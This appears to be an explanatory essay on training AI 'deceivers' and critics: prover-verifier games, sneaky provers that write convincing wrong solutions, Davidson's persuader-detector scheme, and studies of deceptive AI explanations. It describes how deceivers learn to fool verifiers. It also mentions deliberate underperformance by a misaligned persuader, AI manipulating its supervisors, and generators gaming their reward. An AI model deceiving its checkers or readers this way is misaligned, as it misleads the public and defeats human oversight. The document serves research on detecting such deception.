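# Training AI to produce convincing false reasoning: the disinformation risk and the case for automated critics of online claims

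## Why would anyone train an AI to reason falsely?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable. A second model produces inputs on which the first one fails, and developers train the first one on those failures. Researchers have applied the method to reasoning by having one language model write arguments or solutions that look right but are wrong, while another learns to find the flaw. The aim is more trustworthy AI, since a model that can find a well-hidden mistake can check the work of other models or warn the person reading it.

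Developers using this method have to deliberately build a good deceiver to get a good checker. Someone who obtained the deceiver might use it to write persuasive falsehoods for the public. The checker might also help detect falsehoods already circulating online.

### The basic terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. If a government office invents a health tip to discredit a rival's vaccine, it is spreading disinformation, while a person who passes the tip on in good faith is spreading misinformation. Language models can already write both. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the research, covers fake news articles, social media posts, misleading answers and rewritten claims. Many of the studies in it concern general-purpose models that an adversary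 simply prompts.

False reasoning is a narrower category, covering arguments and explanations that look sound but lead to a wrong conclusion. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) uses MISSCI, a dataset of health misinformation that misuses real scientific papers. Each argument in the dataset has an accurate premise P, a fallacious premise F and an inaccurate claim c. P alone does not support c, but P and F together do. Suppose a laboratory study finds that a compound kills a virus in a dish, and a post concludes that the compound cures the infection. The finding is true, but the argument also needs the premise that what works in a dish works in a patient, which the post will probably leave unsaid. A fact-checking system that searches for evidence against the stated facts would find little here, which is why Poliakov and Shvai consider such systems a poor fit for distorted science.

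Ground truth is a trusted record of which answers are correct. In school mathematics, it is the answer key. For a claim about last year's crime figures, it might be an official table, but for many political claims no such record exists.

The models that do the checking are either verifiers or critics. A verifier produces a score for how likely an answer or claim is to be correct. A critic produces a written explanation of what is wrong, so a reader can judge whether the objection is valid. This difference matters a lot for checking claims in public, because a reader who distrusts a score alone has no reasoning to dispute.

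Developers usually train the deceiver and the checker by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a rule gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers don't have to write good outputs by hand, but the model gets better at whatever the rule rewards. A rule that rewards fooling a checker therefore produces a deceiver. Researchers who study prover-verifier games, a form of training in which a prover tries to convince a verifier, call this deceiver a "sneaky prover".

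### The shortage of labelled mistakes

Training the critic on real mistakes instead would require somebody to find those mistakes first.

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why labelling the steps in a model's reasoning is hard even in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. Checking each step takes a person with expertise, particularly when the model that wrote the steps is strong. The labels also become outdated, because developers replace their models quickly and each new model makes somewhat different mistakes. And a single step often has no definite right answer to compare it with, so anyone who wants to automate the labelling must first define "incorrect".

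OpenAI did pay for a large collection of this sort, PRM800K, in which people judged whether each of 800,000 steps in model-written mathematics was right. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained only on such labels can score steps but cannot give useful feedback. *Critique to Verify* (2025) likewise argues that right-or-wrong labels do not teach a model why a solution fails. Written critiques would teach it, but they often have to come from powerful proprietary models, which cost money to use.

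Annotated examples of false reasoning are much scarcer outside mathematics. Poliakov and Shvai attribute language models' poor performance on fallacies to the scarcity of annotated data, and they used 96 human-annotated examples from MISSCI to validate their own models.

Planted errors avoid much of this difficulty. Whoever puts a flaw into a text on purpose knows where it is and what kind of flaw it is. One correct solution can be turned into many flawed ones, each with its error already labelled. *CORRECT* (2025), a paper on failures in teams of cooperating AI agents, uses this approach. It starts from a small set of human-labelled failures, pairs each successful run with the labelled failure most like it, and has a model inject a similar error into that run.

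Developers train a model to write convincing errors because a critic soon learns to catch crude ones and then learns nothing more from them. They therefore reward the error-writing model for getting past the critic. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the generator loses a point when it fails to corrupt a step and scores zero when the critic catches the error, so only an error that deceives the critic earns a positive score. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to invented facts, rewarding fabrications that are hard but not impossible to detect.

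The label is right only if the generator actually planted an error. It may change a step but leave it correct, or find an easier way to collect the reward. The generator in *Hallucination Self-Play* gave trivial or meaningless responses, or refused to answer, until the researchers added a penalty. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, an automatic check compares each altered step with a reference solution, including its numbers and order of operations. This is a sensible safeguard where a reference solution exists, but it is much less clear what would take its place for a post about immigration or diet.

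### Persuader, analyser, detector

*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, which Tom Davidson posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 May 2023, is the fullest early proposal for applying this to human readers. A draft with the same title, dated 7 October 2022, sets out the steps in detail. Davidson was worried about advanced AI systems manipulating the people who supervise them, rather than about internet disinformation. The systems might do this to earn reward for bad work or as part of an attempt to seize power. The draft uses a term from virology, "gain of function" research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to learn how to defend against it.

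The scheme uses three kinds of AI. Developers train a persuader to convince people of some statements that are true and some that are false, and the developers know which are which. They let it manipulate people if that works. An analyser then studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms a person can understand. Finally, the developers train detectors, which are deliberately limited models, to recognise those techniques. The detectors can flag manipulation to a person who is talking to a chatbot or judging a debate between two AI systems, and they can supply the reward for training other models to argue honestly. Because people can understand the techniques, they can check a random sample of the detectors' flags.

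The persuader has to argue for truths as well as falsehoods, because a detector trained only on arguments for falsehoods could not tell manipulation from eloquence. Davidson separates symmetric persuasion techniques, which work about as well for a false conclusion as for a true one, from asymmetric ones, which work much better for the truth. Emotional appeals are presumably symmetric, while the draft's example of an asymmetric technique is deductive reasoning.

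The persuader then tries again to persuade people, who now have the improved detector to help them, so familiar tricks stop working and it is rewarded for finding new ones. An appendix suggests using roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, choosing ones whose answers participants are unlikely to know, and updating the detector after every hundred conversations. The rounds continue until no new techniques appear. Davidson expects the persuader to end up using asymmetric techniques when it argues for something true and imitating them when it argues for something false. If that is right, the detector's task in the late rounds is to catch false reasoning in the sense above, meaning arguments that look like sound proofs but contain a flaw.

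A detector might estimate that an explanation's features, taken together, are three times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. How much this should change a reader's confidence in the claim depends on how common false claims are. If half of all claims are false, a claim flagged this way has a 75 percent chance of being false. If one in ten is false, the chance is only 25 percent, so most flagged claims are true. A training set with equal numbers of true and false claims would hide this problem, but it could reappear with the mix of claims on a real website.

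Davidson says the persuader should stay in a secure environment so that it cannot escape, and developers should never deploy a model that they have optimised to manipulate people. They should release the detector and use the untouched version of the underlying model for everything else. This is supposed to keep the defence ahead, because the detector is trained on the new tricks while the deployed model is never trained to use them.

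The draft also acknowledges that the approach would not scale to superintelligent systems, that some tricks work only in one context and might never show up in testing, and that a misaligned persuader might perform badly on purpose. A detector that examines texts one at a time would miss manipulation by omission, such as a chatbot that never says anything good about a particular group. The draft adds that powerful techniques might leak before anyone had built the defences. Davidson thought the benefits could be fairly large or very small, and wanted experiments to find out.

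### What readers objected to

Readers of the post objected most strongly that the techniques could leak. One pointed out that if the research found techniques that work on people and don't require superhuman intelligence, criminals, autocrats, advertisers and political operatives could use them too. Containing the AI persuader does not solve this, because the knowledge itself is dangerous, and it is difficult to teach the public to resist a technique without revealing it. It is also not obvious that resisting deception is easier to learn than deceiving. The techniques would remain dangerous until everyone had the training or software to resist them, and other AI models might learn the techniques too.

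On the other hand, the same reader pointed out that humans have been deceiving one another, and guarding against it, for as long as they have had complex language. Any trick that works extremely well on us may therefore require abilities that no human deceiver has. That would make the findings less useful to a human propagandist working alone, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from one with a capable model.

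Another commenter thought the proposal would be most useful against large-scale deception (misinformation), and asked whether it would create deceptive technology that would not otherwise exist. I think this is the better question, but it is an empirical one that the comments could not settle. If propagandists are going to develop the same techniques anyway, the research adds little risk and provides a defence.

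Another objection is that the scheme needs statements whose truth the developers know. One reader asked what happens in philosophy, where people agree neither on the answers nor on what counts as a good argument. Some tricks may occur only in such subjects, and training on history or science would not reveal them. Someone suggested in reply that habits of reasoning learned on questions with clear feedback could be applied to questions without it, which is arguably how people manage. The reader agreed that this could help but doubted that it would capture everything. The problem extends well beyond philosophy, because many online arguments mix checkable facts with judgements that have no agreed answer.

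### Flawed arguments with a key

A smaller proposal involves no contest. JD-P, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, proposed building a synthetic dataset of bad arguments with the bad parts labelled, in a short note there last active on 30 April 2024. The dataset would be used to train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories.

JD-P divides the evaluation of an argument into two steps. The first is to check whether the argument contradicts the way a comparable system works, or norms that society accepts elsewhere. Typical flaws here are misleading comparisons and selective evidence. The second is to check whether the argument implies a correct model of its subject, and typical flaws are oversimplified causes and neglected feedback. JD-P thinks the traditional list of fallacies mostly helps with the first step, and that it is unclear how far such checking can go.

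A language model generates the data by building an argument by analogy in stages. The note first gives an honest example about AI regulation, using nuclear energy as the comparison. It then gives instructions for a version about genetically modified organisms, in which the model introduces flaws at several stages and appends a key listing them. The key is the valuable part because it could help train a classifier to locate flaws in an argument as well as detect them. But the model writes the key itself, and the note describes no independent check that the flaws are really there.

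JD-P's note is evidence that people thought of manufacturing flawed arguments for an ordinary reason, which was that they needed data. JD-P goes no further than the classifier and does not discuss misuse or argue for critics of online content, so the note should not count as support for either side of the argument about disinformation.

The same idea can train people. Gwern's essay *Fake Journal Club* proposes teaching critical reading with research papers that contain deliberate errors or invented passages, and suggests having a language model write the fakes so that students get many quick exercises.

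### The two claims

In an appendix to *SPC*, Chen and colleagues warn that someone might misuse their error-writing model, for example by training a general version to produce false and misleading information. They also think it would be worthwhile to research a general critic that automates the review of false information on the internet. Their experiments cover only mathematical reasoning, and they do not weigh the danger against the benefit.

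Ordinary models can already write falsehoods, so a deceiver model adds little risk if that is all it can do. The risk becomes serious if training makes its falsehoods on subjects that matter to the public more convincing than what a propagandist could already produce. It is harder to show that the critic can do enough good to outweigh that harm. The critic would have to work on subjects where nobody has an answer key, people would have to see its objections and believe them when they are right, and the benefit would have to exceed the damage done by whoever got hold of the deceiver.

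## How does the training work, and what does it leave behind?

The best-documented deceiver model came out of an attempt to make AI explanations easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to solve grade-school mathematics problems and write out their reasoning. They first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several ways, its solutions grew longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

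Kirchner and colleagues call the missing property legibility, meaning that a reader can follow a text well enough to spot any error in it. More recent models have the same problem to some degree. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they then solved the problem. Across 12 open models, the reasoning of the more accurate ones tended to be somewhat less useful to the weak models (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th on this measure, although Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

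Kirchner and colleagues tried to remedy this by having a strong model, the prover, write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. A weak verifier is easy to fool, so they also had the prover practise fooling it.

### What a verifier has to get right

The verifier gives each proposed solution a score between 0 and 1, without access to the correct answer. Kirchner and colleagues want the prover and verifier to satisfy both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that on every problem the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

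Neither completeness nor soundness is worth much alone, because a verifier can be complete by accepting every solution or sound by rejecting every one. Completeness is easier to test. Researchers can have the helpful prover solve problems and count how many correct solutions the verifier accepts. To test soundness, they have to look for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. A model's honest mistakes may not include the most misleading ones, so the method needs a prover that tries to deceive the verifier.

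No neural network will meet either condition perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions from provers with limited training against it. Their soundness results therefore depend on which attacks they tried and how long they ran them.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game. In their version, a single prover always argues for the same answer, say "yes", whether or not it is true. The verifier's reward depends on getting the answer right, so the two models share a goal when the true answer is "yes" and are opponents when it is "no". The verifier can use the prover's messages only as far as it can check them.

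Anil and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first and half the true answers are "yes". The prover's penalty on each question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier's best strategy is to give "yes" a probability of 50 percent every time, and the average penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" 99 percent when it is the true answer and 1 percent when it is not, the average penalty is about 2.3. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media disinformation strategy of polluting the supply of information until people cannot tell what is true.

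The game can also fail if the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy. It can then always give that question's answer, and it learns nothing about checking. The game works when the verifier commits to a strategy first and the question comes afterwards. Game theorists call the stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader chooses a strategy knowing that the follower will make the best possible reply. Anil and colleagues prove that in this version the equilibria are exactly the strategies that satisfy completeness and soundness. If both players commit at once, those strategies are still equilibria, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

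The experiments with this game used very small tasks. In one, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus sign. The verifier has to report the plus sign's colour but can look at only part of the grid, and the prover tells it where to look. When the plus sign is not the colour the prover is arguing for, the prover learns to point to the patch that looks most like a plus sign of that colour, and the verifier learns to reject that patch.

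High accuracy during training could be misleading, since the verifier might have learned to detect a quirk in the prover's messages that gives away the answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and they also optimised the messages directly. The verifier still rejected nearly all the false cases. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover rejected none of them. This is good evidence that training against an opponent matters, although the tasks are very different from arguments in ordinary language.

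### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models. They started with a public set of grade-school word problems, added 100,000 problems that they had generated and validated with ChatGPT, and split the collection in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. During training, a program judged each solution only by whether its final answer matched the recorded one, so a solution with a faulty step and the right final number counted as correct.

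Both models belong to the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. Each training round has two phases.

The verifier trains first. It receives a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and learns to score the correct one higher. Training increases the logarithm of σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where V is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Another term keeps the scores centred near zero. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them are correct.

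The researchers train the prover second, using reinforcement learning, and keep the verifier fixed. For each problem, they randomly assign the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The same network plays both roles, and only its instructions differ.

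The sneaky prover soon finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Those solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the prover has to find new ones. Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. Each round therefore trains a new sneaky prover against a better-prepared verifier, and no prover keeps skills from earlier rounds.

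### What the prover earns

The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and the answer key. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the researchers subtract the batch's mean score from each solution's score. A solution above the mean earns that difference if its correctness fits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it does not. A solution at or below the mean gets a reward of −1, whether it is right or wrong.

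Suppose the prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, 0 and −1, for a mean of 0.5. The solution that scores 2 is wrong and the one that scores 1 is correct.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus mean | Reward if sneaky | Reward if helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Correct | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right or wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Right or wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

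In the sneaky role, a fairly convincing correct solution (−0.5) scores higher than an unconvincing wrong one (−1). This is odd for a model meant to deceive, and it departs from the theory, in which any solution that suits the role should beat any that does not. Kirchner and colleagues chose this scoring to put convincingness first, because training went better that way.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives the sneaky prover −2 for any correct solution and the verifier's score for any wrong one. The prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing, and the number of steps it needed to fool the verifier did not rise steadily from round to round. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles. If so, a verifier could do well by recognising the style without learning to check the mathematics.

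They trained a very small classifier to guess which role had produced a solution. With the stricter reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. With the reward in the table, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last. The verifier needs the roles to be hard to tell apart to learn, but this also means that the last deceiver writes much like the honest model, so a reader could not rely on tone or layout to recognise its work.

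### How hard the verifiers became to fool

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers that played only the sneaky role. This ruled out the possibility that the original sneaky prover had done poorly only because it shared a network with the helpful one. They trained the new provers with three rewards, including one based only on the verifier's score, and counted how many training steps each one took to fool the verifier.

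The results depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by pretraining compute. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three attacks kept succeeding against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the training became unstable. In one sample solution to a question about a father's age, the prover rambles about "useful notations" and concludes that the answer is 385 dollars. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round either. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this may be because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, though they cannot rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

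The gap between the two models thus seems to help, within limits, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to check powerful models with weaker ones. But the researchers chose the 8,000-step limit, and they acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete. The tests show that fooling the later verifiers takes more computation, but they don't show that it is impossible.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

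The main human study tested whether solutions that suit a small verifier also suit people. Seventy-five people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four participants whose results were indistinguishable from guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

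Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. It gained only about half as much accuracy as the model rewarded purely for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The benefit surprisingly carried over to people, even though no human judgement went into the reward. The incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the study shows that people got better at catching honest errors in clearer writing. It does not show whether they could catch a model that was trying to mislead them. Because of the time limit, the study also tested how quickly people could check a solution, and someone with ten minutes and a pencil would presumably do better.

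### The sneaky prover

The training produces a verifier exposed to many deceptive solutions, a helpful prover that explains its solutions clearly, and a sneaky prover that writes convincing but wrong solutions.

The sneaky prover's early work is often absurd. In a round 1 example, it responds to a question about how many glasses of lemonade remain after a sale with speculation about the seller's relatives. By round 3 the errors are small. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution adds the rooms correctly, and its only error is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then sensibly rounds up to four whole gallons, which makes the result look natural, and charges each person $100. The right answer is three gallons and $75 each.

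Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score the validity of short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average score rose over the rounds, so most of each solution was becoming sounder. But the lowest score within a solution stayed very low, which means GPT-4 could still find the faulty part. At least on these problems, the deceiver had not learned to hide its errors from a strong model that checked the text piece by piece.

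The evidence about human readers is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had one minute for each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but the share fell over the rounds. Everyone saw the solutions in order from round 0 over a month, so the judges may have done worse on later rounds because the errors were subtler or because the judges were tired. They may also have improved with practice, in which case the pilot would understate how much harder the errors had become. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed and explain why in an appendix. Their abstract reports the fall in human accuracy without this warning, so anyone who cites it as proof that the training makes models better at deceiving people should know that it rests on ten people and a confounded design.

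According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier. Even then, the prover may still fool readers who do not have the verifier to help them. It has practised only on word problems, so it is unclear whether its skill would carry over to persuading people about public matters.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could plant errors for training critics. They discuss the limits of their method at length but don't mention misuse in the main text or the appendices. This omission matters partly because the helpful and sneaky provers are one network, so a company that released the helpful prover's weights would also be releasing the sneaky prover.

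In the ethics statement of *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) acknowledge that these games involve training a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier at least some of the time, and that making AI systems as persuasive as possible could lead to the manipulation of people. They present this as a concern to keep in mind as systems improve, but they did not test for it.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

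Hammond and Adam-Day's main contribution is a version of the game in which the verifier can question the prover over several rounds. In the original game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Some claims are much easier to check by asking questions. Suppose a prover claims that two networks have the same shape. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask for its counterpart in the other, which a prover making a false claim would struggle to provide.

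They tested this on computer code, using pairs of human-written solutions to programming problems. They had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one solution in each pair, then checked that the altered program was still valid Python but failed at least one test. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. With questioning, the verifier's accuracy improved by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone.

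Some of that advantage came from a weak comparison. The lone verifier had come to reject too many programs, because each round of training used only the cases it had judged correctly in the round before. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this, its average accuracy rose a lot, while that of the versions with a prover changed little. But in every version of the game, the correction reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on every attempt, which may matter more for safety than average accuracy.

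A deceiver can also attack a correct solution. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a helpful critic points out real errors in wrong solutions, and a misleading critic invents errors in correct ones. The model that wrote the solution does not know which critic it is facing. It is rewarded for accepting good criticism and for keeping a correct answer under false criticism, while the misleading critic is rewarded for getting it to abandon a correct answer. This training produces a model that writes plausible objections to true statements. This is a concern for anyone planning an automated critic of online claims, because a false objection to an accurate post is itself misinformation.

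### Separating the solver from the explainer

The legibility tax arises because one model has to both solve the problem and explain the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) assign these tasks to separate models. They train a solver only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the faithful translator, rewrites the solver's reasoning in a form the verifier can check, and has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. The deceiver in this version is a "sneaky translator", which writes a convincing case for an incorrect answer.

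Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer. Otherwise it would have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid, and if it were bad at math, it might give the correct answer by accident. The change means it only has to make a wrong answer convincing. It also puts the model in roughly the position of a propagandist who knows the facts and wants people to believe something else.

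They tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable because Kim and Lee's prover had to write its polished solution without working through the problem first, which they acknowledge may explain part of its poor score. The loss was much smaller in the original OpenAI experiment, where accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model rewarded only for right answers.

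It is also unclear whether the translations became easier for people to check, because Kim and Lee ran no human study. One pair of their sample outputs is troubling. In the problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the correct total is 168. After eight rounds, the sneaky translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and gives that as the answer. The faithful translator also calculates 126, then writes 168 without showing the addition. The two arguments are nearly identical, and the false answer follows more naturally from the steps shown. One example proves little, but it shows how a solution can become shorter and tidier without becoming easier to check.

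The sneaky translator did improve by one measure. At the start, it argued for a wrong answer of 210 books and ended by saying that the verifier would surely be convinced. By round 8, it no longer made such claims, and its mistake was one a hurried student might make. It also needed more training in round 2 than in round 1 to find arguments that worked, which suggests that the verifier was improving too. When Kim and Lee reproduced the ordinary game on the same models, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores by round 4, and they stopped there.

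The size of the models matters for the risk. Kirchner and colleagues had OpenAI's models and computing power, while Kim and Lee used small models that anyone can download and adjusted only a tiny part of each translator's weights. A research group with modest resources could use this training method, so a similarly modest propaganda operation presumably could too, though the resulting deceptive model has learned only to give wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

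### Deception by instruction alone

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested how well a model deceives a verifier without adversarial training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend wrong answers to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, which could question it for up to 12 rounds. They did not tell Haiku about the deception.

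Sonnet succeeded in 12 runs, or 6.1 percent. When the researchers also told it that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, it succeeded in 18, or 9.1 percent. The difference could be due to chance. No one has run the same test with a prover trained in the game, so the experiment provides a baseline but does not show how much the training would add.

A checker that does not understand the subject can fail even when no one is trying to deceive it. Haiku did worse against honest mistakes. In ordinary runs on the same questions, it accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong answers, or 14.9 percent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the questions Sonnet gets wrong are probably hard for Haiku too. The pattern was stronger on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions. Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's false answers there without any change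 and only 25 percent of its true ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was true.

### Everything depends on the answer key

The training uses ground truth at every stage, both to label the solutions the verifier learns from and to check whether the prover has done what its role requires. Without it, the researchers could reward the prover only for being convincing, and they could not tell whether a convincing solution was a successful lie or a good explanation. If the answer key contained errors, the sneaky prover would earn rewards for correct solutions and the verifier would learn to reject them.

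Later work has used answer keys to check individual steps of reasoning. Chen and colleagues had a key that covered only final answers, but needed to know whether their error-writing model had really spoiled a particular step. They have another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They count the altered step as a real error if the model reaches the right answer at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. Similarly, Hammond and Adam-Day count a bug as real when the program fails its tests. Both methods need a trusted final result to judge the reasoning.

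Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant wherever ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect. They also require that people can justify the answer in words, which rules out tasks like recognising a face, since most of us cannot explain how we do it. For problems without known answers, they suggest checking whether a model's answers agree with one another, or how convincing they are. But answers may agree because they repeat a popular falsehood, and a deceiver's answers would also be convincing.

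They also hope that a verifier trained on many subjects with known answers would work on subjects without them. They could not test this because they used only one set of school problems. It is even less clear whether such a verifier could catch real misinformation.

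## Does false reasoning mislead people more than a bare false claim?

A deceiver model is useful to a propagandist only if people believe a false claim more when they see the model's arguments for it than when they see the claim alone. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news headlines and 589 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

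Each participant rated 20 headlines, some true and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. For 289 participants, the verdict was only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the other 300 also saw a reason. About half the verdicts were wrong, which the researchers revealed only at the end.

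GPT-3, a model now several generations old, wrote the explanations by completing the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for 40 headlines. The researchers checked the facts and logic, then kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The two sets did not differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for 2 April. In the deceptive explanation, this was true because the organisation was launching a national bus tour to publicise a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology".

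### What a reason added

A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason to the label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The reasons made the deception more effective, but the label had the larger effect. The regression that Danry and colleagues describe seems to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback. If so, these figures combine the harm from wrong verdicts with the benefit from correct ones.

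Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This result, which gives the paper its title, is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison, and they measured only how far a rating moved. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can go up by one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If participants started out roughly right, their ratings had more room to move after deceptive explanations, even if those explanations were no better as arguments.

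*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same research, covers about 600 more people who rated trivia. One of its sample items wrongly lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, with an honest explanation about matte black paint and a deceptive one saying that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders really are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by the "deceptive" explanation ended up with the correct answer. The headline results don't depend on this item, but it shows how much these experiments rely on their answer keys.

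### Why reasons persuade

Danry and colleagues draw on older psychology research to explain the effect. In a 1978 experiment, people were more likely to agree to a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. People also tend to accept explanations that fit what they already believe, and to overestimate how well they understand complicated things.

A reason also gives the reader something to check besides the claim, and the reason may be true. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot defending the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The chatbot mentions lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography, which vaccine makers use. A reader who looks them up will find that they are real processes and may feel reassured, although there is no evidence that either emits much greenhouse gas. The health arguments in the MISSCI dataset work the same way.

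The logic of an explanation also affected how much it misled people. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is right. The bus tour explanation is invalid, since Planned Parenthood could run a tour without planning any event for 2 April. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when its deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. That difference is about as large as the advantage of explanations over bare labels. For true headlines, the researchers found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations.

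Danry and colleagues therefore suggest that teaching people logic might protect them. This is plausible, but with only 28 headlines, each group contains just a handful of explanations, so a few odd items could have produced the difference. Logic alone also would not expose a false premise in a valid argument. People who did well on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no better protected than anyone else. Those who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

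### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

If arguments for true claims were much more persuasive than arguments for false ones, using AI to make arguments easy to produce might do more good than harm. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using questions with checkable answers. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the rest. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

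| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
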